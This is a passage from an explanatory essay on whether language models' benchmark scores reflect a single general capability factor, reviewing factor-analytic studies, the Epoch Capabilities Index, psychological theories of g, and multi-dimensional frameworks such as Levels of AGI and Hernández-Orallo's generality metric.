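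Burnell and colleagues selected three factors using a procedure that balances accuracy against simplicity. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (skill at predicting the next piece of a text). Together, the three factors accounted for 82 percent of the variance. Models trained further to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). A single total would hide this pattern because the higher and lower scores would partly cancel out.

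Burnell and colleagues had 29 models, a small sample for estimating the 351 correlations between 27 tasks. They acknowledge that the three factors fitted the data somewhat poorly by the usual statistical measures. A second analysis with a Bayesian method, which copes better with small samples, produced three similar groups of tasks.

The data that yield three factors also support a fairly good single number. The 27 tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, so a plain average of the standardised scores captures 57 percent of the variance, and the first principal component must capture at least that much. Three numbers capture about four fifths.

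Ilić and Gignac worked with far more models. They began with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, then filtered out near copies, which would have made the sample look larger and more varied than it was. The strictest filter left 591 models, and two looser ones, which left 1,599 and 2,415, gave very similar results. The twelve tests covered four abilities from the theory of human intelligence: reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Ilić and Gignac found strong evidence of a general factor, along with a smaller factor that the knowledge and reading tests shared. They think a reliable general factor would justify giving each model an overall score.

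Burnell's three factors and the single general factor that Ilić and Gignac later found are closer results than they look. Burnell's factors correlate with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, as they would if a general factor lay above them, and Ilić and Gignac also found a narrower factor beneath their general one. The *ADELE technical blog* says the two results conflict because such studies don't meet the preconditions for factor analysis. One of those preconditions is a sufficiently varied set of tests, which does matter.

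A single number summarises the scores of more recent models even better. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so it accounted for more than half of the variance in each one.

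A figure of 75 percent means that predicting a model's standardised result on one of these benchmarks from its general score gives a typical error about half as large as guessing the average. In people, where the factor accounts for about 45 percent, the error falls by only about a quarter. One number therefore summarises language models' results on these ten benchmarks better than it summarises people's test scores, whatever causes the correlations. An error of half a standard deviation is still large compared with the gap between two models of similar strength, so the general score is much more useful for comparing a strong model with a weak one than for choosing between two strong ones.

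Haznitrama and colleagues think the strong factor partly reflects a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. They therefore adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people and gave the set, called NeuroCognition, to ten models. In one test, the model completes a pattern of shapes or symbols. In another, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without wasting moves, and in the third it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. The overall NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, the original ten and one more.

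The picture version of the pattern test, however, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, since the true correlation could easily be as high as 0.6. But the result shows how a one-factor finding could depend on which tests are chosen. If benchmarks mostly test similar skills, they will yield one strong factor even if models also have important abilities that vary independently of it.

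### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis works best when every model has taken every test, and AI developers rarely provide such data. They stop using a benchmark once their models get nearly everything right, and they don't run old models on new benchmarks. Even if they did, hard tests couldn't distinguish between weak models. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

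That example comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who developed a way of placing models on one scale even if they have never taken the same test. The research organisation Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It rests on one formula:

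expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59 and 72 percent. ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range, since a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on it, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI.

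#### Joining benchmarks that no model spans

Benchmarks can be compared through models that have taken more than one of them. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50 percent on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A newer model scores 88 percent on the easy test, which by the formula puts it 20 points above the old one. It scores 27 percent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 10 points above the newer model's capability. A third model takes only the hard test and scores 50 percent, which puts it 30 points above the old model, even though the two have no test in common.

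In practice, the slopes are unknown too, and the scores contain errors, so a computer has to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues looked for the values that predicted scores closest to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch's current version uses Bayesian statistics, which also give a range of plausible capabilities for each model. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the extremes help little in estimating a model's capability. Neither version uses a model's release date or the computing power used to train it.

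#### The values and what they mean

The benchmark scores don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, at about 142. A model at 170 would be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the scale has no true zero, so these values don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

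Epoch AI's *FAQ* makes a stronger claim, that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. If so, the index would provide the equal steps forecasters need to describe the shape of a curve. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that the distances between AI models come from the statistical model's assumptions. The same is true of IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

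Epoch's steps have a definite meaning in terms of test scores, though the objection is right about intelligence. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, each 10-point gain multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7, wherever the model starts. Using a different S-shaped curve could change the distances between models with the same scores, but it would be less likely to change their order, at least where they are far apart.

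Ho and colleagues tested how much the single number captures by using it to predict benchmark scores. The predictions accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 percent on those with more than 25. Because most of these scores had been used to build the scale, they also used the number to predict time horizons, which the research organisation METR estimates. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given rate of success. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from the single number to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 percent of the models METR had assessed and tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85 percent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks. Newer models tend to do better on both measures, which helps to explain the close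 fit, but the single number still predicted time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did.

### What the single number misses

Ho and colleagues write that their formula assumes capability is one number, "which is of course not the case", and that they chose this assumption mainly for simplicity. They found that some models departed from its predictions in consistent ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse.

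Such differences matter most among the leading models. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten scored within about 0.2 units of one another on their original scale, at a time when the best score was rising by 0.55 units a year. That spread equals less than five months of progress. Someone choosing among these models for a particular job would learn more from scores on relevant benchmarks than from the overall ranking.

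In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for a pattern in what the main number leaves out. He ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, and the largest were close together, from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions, so no single kind of test dominates it.

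The second component gives positive weights to benchmarks that require a model to operate a computer, do simulated office work or build a factory in a video game. It gives negative weights to benchmarks that test understanding videos, predicting simple physical events from pictures, and the hardest mathematics. Burnham first read this as skill at tasks that require many actions, combined with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague recognised the pattern as Claude's. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and Burnham named it "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues summarise it as strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

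The five models with the lowest Claudiness scores were all from OpenAI, and they included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini. Claudiness describes a model's mix of strengths and is uncorrelated with its overall level, because the method makes the second component uncorrelated with the first. The evidence for Claudiness is modest. In the parallel analysis, it was barely larger than the second component of random data, and all the later components looked like noise. Burnham also had to fill gaps in the table with estimates based on the five most similar models, which can make models look more alike than they are.

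Burnham's first component explains less of the variance than the 75 percent that Haznitrama and colleagues found. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the two analyses used different models and methods. But Burnham's benchmarks also covered a wide range of tasks, including video and computer use, and adding unusual tests to a set generally reduces the share of the variance that one number can capture.

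The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. If Epoch split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered them separately, that benchmark would count almost twice, without any new data. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and say their selection probably favours mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and computer security. A model might have 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, meaning it does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as a typical model at 160 but less well elsewhere. For the security index, Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks, because the general index contained almost none on that subject. A model could therefore become far better at breaking into computers with little effect on its general score, unless its other abilities also improved.

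Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. Some specialised systems don't appear on the index at all. A calculator, for example, could not get the four middling scores needed to qualify, since it cannot attempt most of the benchmarks. The evidence for a common factor comes entirely from systems that can take all or most of the same tests. It supports ranking language models against one another, with some loss of detail, but it gives no reason to expect a machine built only to do sums to be good at reading or programming too.

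## What the common factor in test scores means

A common factor shows that test scores rise and fall together, but not why. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates two things that people call g. One is a summary, the first principal component calculated from a set of test scores. The other is a cause, a single capacity inside each person or model that makes the scores correlate. The summary can exist without the cause, just as a price index summarises how the prices of bread, fuel and rent rise together without causing them to rise.

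Whether the common factor causes the scores or only summarizes them matters most for tasks that nobody has tested. If one capacity produces all the scores, a model with more of it should also do better on new tasks. If the factor is just a summary, we can use it to predict performance on a new task only when we have some reason to think the task resembles the old ones.

### Three explanations from psychology

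Spearman thought of general ability as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists identified it with how fast the brain processes information, or with a particular network of brain areas.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without any such ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. For example, if there are 100 unrelated processes and each test score is the sum of 60 chosen at random, two tests share 36 processes on average, and their scores correlate at about 0.6. With twelve such tests, the first principal component would capture about 63 percent of the variance, although probably none of the 100 processes contributes to all twelve. Process overlap theory is a recent explanation of the same kind.

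A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities strengthen one another as they develop. A child who reads well can learn more from an arithmetic book, and arithmetic may help with some kinds of reading. Suppose children's potential in reading is unrelated to their potential in arithmetic, but each skill ends up equal to its own potential plus half the level of the other skill. The two skills will then correlate at 0.8.

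Factor analysis can't show which of these explanations is right, because all three can produce the same table of correlations. Researchers can also check whether different sets of tests yield the same factor. In people they do, and Krakauer cites a study in which factors from separately designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. Both one shared ability and Thomson's theory would explain this result. In Thomson's theory, the factors would match because a long enough set of tests draws on nearly all the processes.

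Developers could learn more from an experiment in which they train a language model further on one skill and see which other scores rise. If Thomson was right, only scores on tests that share processes with that skill should rise. None of the factor studies described here tried this.

### Size, training data and release date

Language models also differ from one another in ways that people don't, including size and training data. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models trained on more text tend to do better at most tasks. A model trained on more of the internet, or on a cleaner selection from it, could improve in law, history and programming at once, though text used to train every model can't explain why one outscores another.

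Release date is a third reason that test scores correlate. Krakauer points out that models aren't independent draws from a population, as people in a psychological study roughly are. Each developer tries to improve on the last model, often with the well-known benchmarks in mind, so later models score higher than early ones on tests of every kind. This alone would make scores on any two tests correlate.

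These could all explain the common factor, but none of them is an ability. If size explained the whole factor, the single number would reflect something real, but that would be how engineers built the models, and size might affect scores through hundreds of separate skills. Release date is only a proxy for whatever developers changed between models.

### How the factor changed between 2019 and 2025

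Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42 percent of the possible scores were available. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82.

Krakauer's main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five tests: general knowledge, arithmetic word problems, competition mathematics, short computer programs, and graduate-level science. The first component captured 90 percent of the variance. To remove the effect of time, he fitted a straight line to each test's scores against release date and analyzed only each model's distance from that line. The first component of these distances still captured 77 percent of their variance, and all ten pairs of tests still correlated positively. Progress over time therefore explains part of the factor, but a model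 that scores above the trend for its release date on one of these tests still tends to do so on the others.

Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, this time without the science test so that more models qualified.

| Period | Models | Variance captured by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
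| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He interprets these figures as showing a general factor that strengthened and then weakened. In his account, every laboratory followed the same approach until early 2024, training larger networks on more text. They then began to specialise, for instance in models that reason at length before answering, and the models' abilities became less correlated.

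The last figure can't support this account because it comes from four models on four tests, and Krakauer acknowledges that no significance test is possible with so few. In a table of random numbers that size, the first component would still capture a little over 60 percent of the variance on average. The first figure, from three models, is just as weak.

The fall between the two middle periods is better evidence. It also appears when the science test is included, as a drop from 92 to 77 percent with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that time can't explain it, because models within one period were released close together. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months and included both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models in his main analysis, and GPT-4, which is more than halfway from the weakest model to the strongest on his scale.

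If the later models were closer together in general level, the correlations would have fallen without any specialisation. Suppose each score is the sum of a general level and a part specific to that test, and the general level has three times the standard deviation of the specific part. Any two tests then correlate at 0.9. Halving only the spread of general levels lowers the correlation to 0.69. Krakauer's average correlation on the four tests fell from 0.90 to 0.73, so a narrower range of general levels could account for the whole drop.

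Krakauer puts more emphasis on a change in the factor's direction, meaning the weights it gives to the five tests. Adding DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from 2024, to the sample moved this direction by 6.4 degrees. Most other models moved it less, but two sets of weights only 6.4 degrees apart would still rank models almost identically.

#### What remains without the factor

Krakauer then subtracted the first component from the five test scores to see which still correlated. Competition mathematics and graduate science correlated at 0.59, and arithmetic word problems and programming at 0.53. General knowledge belonged to neither pair. Most of the other correlations were negative, down to −0.80 between word problems and graduate science. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain in one kind of task at the expense of another.

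Much of that negative pattern comes from the method. The first component gave the five tests almost equal weights, so subtracting it is close to subtracting each model's average. A model that is above its average on one test must be below it on others. Five remainders that cancel out this way correlate at about −0.25 on average, whatever the models are like, and Krakauer found −0.24. The negative correlations are therefore poor evidence of a trade-off.

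The two positive pairs are more interesting because the method makes positive pairs less likely, but parallel analysis found no second component larger than expected by chance. The link between mathematics and science was also unstable, falling from 0.92 in the period to March 2024 to 0.13 in the next. The pairs are a reasonable hypothesis to test with more models.

### Whether the factor is only size

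Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used far more models, taking 4,395 from a public leaderboard of open models. He analyzed their scores on 19 short tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, counting objects, and keeping track of items as people swap them. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Kearns suspected that the general factors in earlier studies mostly measured model size.

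Scores on the 19 tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. Kearns predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, using an S-shaped curve, and then correlated the prediction errors across tasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48, which is still about as high as the average correlation between mental tests in people. Models of the same size therefore also differ in some general way, perhaps because some had better data or training methods.

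In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared. Size accounted for only 47 percent of the differences between models on this factor, although Kearns calls it a proxy for size.

Kearns then built his own statistical model. Unlike the ordinary kind, it treats an AI model's size as a cause that acts on several abilities, and it stretches scores near the bottom and top of each test, because going from 90 to 95 percent halves an AI model's errors while going from 50 to 55 removes only a tenth. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance.

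Stretching the scores was enough to break up the dominant factor, so this result doesn't prove that size had produced it. He also fitted a version with the stretched scores and no size term, and its three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent. Adding size barely changed these shares.

Kearns also tested how well his statistical model predicts the scores of AI models. He withheld one task at a time and estimated each AI model's abilities from the other 18. He used the weakest 80 percent of AI models to work out how those abilities related to scores on the withheld task, then predicted the scores of the strongest 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.16 with his model, 1.47 with ordinary principal components, and 3.56 with size alone. The gap between the first two isn't statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it comes from a single task. Size alone did much worse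 than either, which is further evidence that the tests measure more than size.

In his analysis, two standard measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity favour including size, but the advantage in prediction could be due to chance.

### A dominant factor that misses something

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found a clearer disagreement of this kind and explained how it arises. He took scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or multi-step jobs, such as operating a computer by typed commands or handling a bank's customer requests. Zhu asked whether these four measure anything the others don't, and fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

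Ninety-six entries, covering 89 distinct models because some were the same model with different settings, had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first principal component captured 79.4 percent of the variance, and parallel analysis retained only one factor. The four economic tests formed no factor of their own, even after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date. By this structural test, they measure the same general capability as the other eight benchmarks.

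For the predictive test, he withheld one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77 percent of the variance in the withheld scores, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. The improvement is small, but its 95 percent interval excludes zero, so one number is not enough by this test.

Zhu explains that the two tests have different thresholds. With 96 entries, parallel analysis required a second factor to have an eigenvalue (a measure of a component's size) of 1.57, and the second component reached only 0.91. A pattern too small to meet that threshold can still improve predictions. So when parallel analysis retains one factor, it shows only that any second dimension is too small to distinguish from noise in a sample of that size.

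The predictive result doesn't show that economic work is a separate ability either, because the three factors also improved predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks. A single number misses something about the whole set of tests, including the economic ones. The improvement also depends on the prediction method. Three factors predicted better than one number with methods that add up weighted scores, but worse with methods based on decision trees, although the tree-based methods predicted the economic scores less well overall.

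Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on Zhu's factor. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. This drop of 14.9 points fell just short of the 15 he had set in advance, and he reports it as a failure. The uncertainty is large, with an interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. When he counted each model only once, the drop was 24 points.

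He doesn't treat the part of the common factor that tracks release date as an error, because later models really are better. Whether to include it depends on the comparison. Someone asking how much AI has improved since 2023 should include it, but a company choosing between two models released in the same month should leave it out.

The size of the first factor also depends on how a researcher scales the scores. Stretching the scores at the extremes broke up the dominant factor in Kearns's data, but a similar transformation raised the first factor's share to 92 percent in Zhu's. A statement such as "one factor explains 75 percent" therefore applies to a particular combination of models, tests and scaling method.

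### A general factor for creativity

Most of the benchmarks in these studies have correct answers. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) looked for a general factor in creative work, where many answers can be good. It tested 83 models on 67 sets of problems and grouped the results into six areas: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, storytelling, figurative language, and humour. One factor accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance across the six areas.

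This figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because each area score is an average over many sets of problems, and averages correlate more strongly than their parts. If single sets correlated at only 0.3, averages of ten would correlate at 0.81, and the first component of six such averages would explain about 84 percent of the variance. So even with this strong factor, how well a model does could vary a good deal from one creative task to another. The leaders also differ between areas. Kimi K2.5, for example, came first in problem solving but didn't reach the top five in any other area.

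The creativity scores correlated at 0.55 with a test of reasoning by analogy, at 0.62 with a benchmark of general knowledge, and at 0.69 with the number of parameters, among the 42 models that disclose it. The single factor remained when Beaty and colleagues statistically removed the reasoning scores. They conclude that creativity is related to reasoning and knowledge but separable from both. The correlations are consistent with that, though they will fall short of 1 partly because of random error in the tests.

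Language models performed more evenly than people across five tasks that both completed. This fits the explanation that the common factor comes from building models in similar ways. A person can spend years on poetry and never try engineering, whereas developers train most language models on a broad mix of subjects.

Beaty and colleagues also found that, on these five tasks, telling models to "be creative" instead of "be effective" raised scores about four times as much as turning on reasoning mode, though the two experiments used different groups of models. Such a short instruction doesn't give a model any new ability. Some of the differences between models on such tests may therefore reflect how readily they offer unusual answers, and that readiness would raise scores in all six areas at once.

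### The factor depends on which systems are in the sample

Every study so far compared language models with one another. The invented scores below show what can happen when other machines join the sample.

| System | Arithmetic | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Model H | 20 | 30 |
| Model J | 40 | 45 |
| Model K | 60 | 60 |
| Model L | 80 | 75 |
| Model M | 90 | 90 |
| Calculator | 100 | 0 |
| Essay-only program | 0 | 100 |

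Among the five language models, arithmetic and essay scores correlate at 0.99, so one number summarises both almost perfectly. Adding the calculator and the essay-only program lowers the correlation to about −0.28. The first principal component of all seven systems would give the two tests weights of opposite sign, with the calculator at one end and the essay program at the other. It would measure how far a system leans towards arithmetic or essays rather than its general ability.

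Model M still dominates the other four language models, and one number is still enough to compare those five. But the correlation of 0.99 applied only to that group. It held because whatever made one of those models better at arithmetic also made it better at essays, which isn't true of a calculator.

Factor studies leave out machines like calculators, so a common factor among language models can rank language models but not machines in general. The same problem would arise for future AI systems built very differently from today's models, and only tests of those systems could show whether the factor still held.

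### Intelligence as a loose abstraction

In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander defends "intelligence" as a word that is useful even if it works only within limits. He is answering the charge that people who expect an intelligence explosion must believe intelligence is a perfect essence, like one of Plato's forms. He replies that they need it to exist only in the fuzzy way most concepts do, as "bundles of useful correlations".

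Alexander compares intelligence to strength, an analogy that resembles Felten's centre fielder. The boxer Mike Tyson would beat Alexander's grandmother at lifting weights, boxing, gripping and many other things. We just say he is "stronger" because listing them all would take too long and the same person would win nearly every time. But "stronger" has no clear meaning when we compare Tyson with the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

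Alexander says that if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither helped anyone win a fight, we should abandon the word "strength". He argues that intelligence passes this test about as well as strength does. Scores on the mathematical and verbal halves of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, while grip strength in a person's left and right hands correlates at 0.76.

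He also argues that AI test scores correlate because larger networks with better designs and more training data learn a very wide range of tasks better, which is why GPT-4 does much better than GPT-2 at nearly everything. The "bitter lesson" of his title is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for the finding that more computing power and data beat researchers' attempts to build understanding in by hand. Alexander therefore attributes the common factor largely to scale and doesn't need a separate faculty of intelligence to explain it. The results on size and release date are consistent with this, although Kearns's figures suggest that the number of parameters is only part of the explanation.

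Alexander defends the idea of an intelligence explosion in the same way. He imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger, and we can understand this without an exact definition of strength. He claims only that the idea of an intelligence explosion makes sense, and leaves open whether one will happen.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, accepts much of this for people but doubts it carries over to machines. It describes a hypothetical "football quotient" that adds up a person's scores for dribbling, shooting and other football skills. The quotient would hide the difference between a tall player who heads the ball well and a fast one who can't defend, but it would predict fairly well how good people are at football, and probably at basketball too.

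Suppose the football test has a written part and a physical part. According to the reply, scores on the two would probably correlate moderately among American adults, because people who play the game learn its rules. GPT-4 might reach the top one percent on the written part, but it couldn't take part in the physical one. A trained monkey might do well on the physical part but couldn't take the written one. On this view, people's abilities correlate largely because nearly everyone has working vision, long-term memory, language and control of their limbs. An AI system may have any of these without the others. According to the reply, then, whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car is a bad question, but intelligence is a useful idea for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4.

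The football example, like the calculator in the table, limits Alexander's argument without refuting it. By his own test, a word for a set of correlations is useful only where the correlations hold. They hold well among language models and among people, but not when the comparison includes calculators, trained monkeys and self-driving cars.

Some of the reply's other examples are out of date. It says that GPT-4 might pass the bar exam but couldn't represent a client over several meetings because it had no long-term memory, and that an AI system playing the video game Minecraft couldn't build a house because it saw so poorly. Developers have since added vision and tool use to many language models. A reader commenting on *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* anticipated this, suggesting that the amount of computation might play the role of g in AI systems and that a model with several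 senses could soon write the software for football-playing robots.

If developers keep combining these functions in one system, a single number will be able to summarize more of the abilities that people care about. How well it summarizes them will still depend on whether the new functions improve together, and Burnham's Claudiness pattern suggests that computer use and vision don't entirely do so. For systems that differ in whether they can see, remember or move, the reply recommends several factors instead of one quotient.

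## Describing capability with several numbers

When one number leaves out too much, evaluators can report two, ten or eighteen. They still have to decide what each number measures and how to score it, and several of them combine the numbers again in the end. The calculator is a good test of each method, because an accurate description should show that it is unbeatable at arithmetic and can do nothing else.

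### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes an AI system by its performance and its generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The paper classifies systems on a grid with six levels of performance and two of generality.

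| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software, compilers | People doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
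| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The chatbots of 2023 reached the Competent level on some tasks, such as short essays and simple programs, but only the Emerging level on most others, including mathematics. Morris and colleagues therefore called them "Emerging AGI". Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued that the same models were already AGI because they could do so many things. Morris and colleagues replied that a general system also has to be reliably good at those things.

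Morris and colleagues put the calculator at Level 0 in their table because they don't count it as AI. It outperforms everyone at arithmetic, so by the definition of Level 5 it would sit next to the chess program Stockfish. They are judging it by what sort of machine it is, although their first principle is to define AGI by what a system can do and not by how it does it.

A general system's level is its minimum performance over "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. Suppose a system performs at the 95th percentile on 70 percent of tasks, at the 55th on another 20 percent, and at the 20th on the last 10 percent. It is an Expert if the required share is 70 percent, Competent if it is 90 percent, and Emerging if it is 100 percent. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100 percent,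 since people have general intelligence without performing consistently on every task. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks, so the list would never be final.

Percentiles also depend on who is in the comparison group. Only adults who can read Latin count as skilled at translating it, so a Competent Latin translator has to beat half of a small and unusually educated group, while the group for letter writing is far larger. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 audit of AGI definitions, credits the framework with making generality explicit but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. It adds that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

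Two columns are also very few for generality, which comes in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes these levels as depending on the number and diversity of tasks that an agent masters. More levels allow finer comparisons, but they still require a way to count tasks.

### Capability and generality as difficulty rises

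In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) arrange problems by difficulty rather than by kind, and examine how a system's success falls as the problems get harder. They call a system fully general if it solves every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that a system solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under this curve, and its generality Γ depends on how tightly its successes are packed at the easy end:

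Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1 / S

The spread, S, is zero when the curve stays at 100 percent up to a certain difficulty and then drops straight to 0 percent. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised generality, which runs from −1 to 1 and makes systems of different capability easier to compare.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and three programs each have a capability of 4.

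| Problems solved | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those up to difficulty 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 percent at every difficulty | 4 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Only those above difficulty 6 | 4 | 6.9 | −1 |

If the test has equally many problems at each difficulty, all three programs solve 40 percent of the problems. We can use a problem's difficulty to predict whether the first or third program will solve it, but difficulty doesn't help us predict whether the second will. Only the first program reliably solves every easy problem.

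A calculator resembles the second program. If arithmetic makes up 5 percent of the problems at every difficulty, the calculator solves only that 5 percent, so its capability is 0.5 and its normalised generality is 0. Normalising matters here because the calculator has so few successes that its spread is only 2.2, and the plain formula 1/S would rate it as more general than a program that solves 40 percent of everything.

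The result also depends on the pool of problems. On a test made up only of multiplications, with difficulty measured by the number of digits, an eight-digit calculator solves everything up to its limit and nothing beyond it, which gives it perfect generality. The formulas measure how evenly a system covers the pool, so the result is meaningful only if the test's designers include a wide enough range of problems.

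Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 48 people and 12 programs on continuing sequences of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. The two programs solved some hard sequences built on such steps but failed easy ones built on other patterns.

Capability and generality describe a single individual, unlike a common factor, which describes differences within a group. In a maze test taken by 496 people, no factor explained more than 12.3 percent of the variance, yet some of them had very high generality. About 13 percent had negative generality, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. Capability and generality were almost uncorrelated.

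The choice of difficulty measure can also change the results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, using two measures of how hard each flower was to classify. A different program had the highest generality under each measure. Choosing a measure would be harder still for a test covering many kinds of work, since long multiplication is difficult for people and recognising a friend is easy, while for most of the history of computing the reverse was true for machines.

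If two systems both have perfect generality, meaning each solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, the more capable one solves every problem the other solves. One number is then enough to rank them, provided everyone accepts the same order of difficulty.

### Generality as average performance

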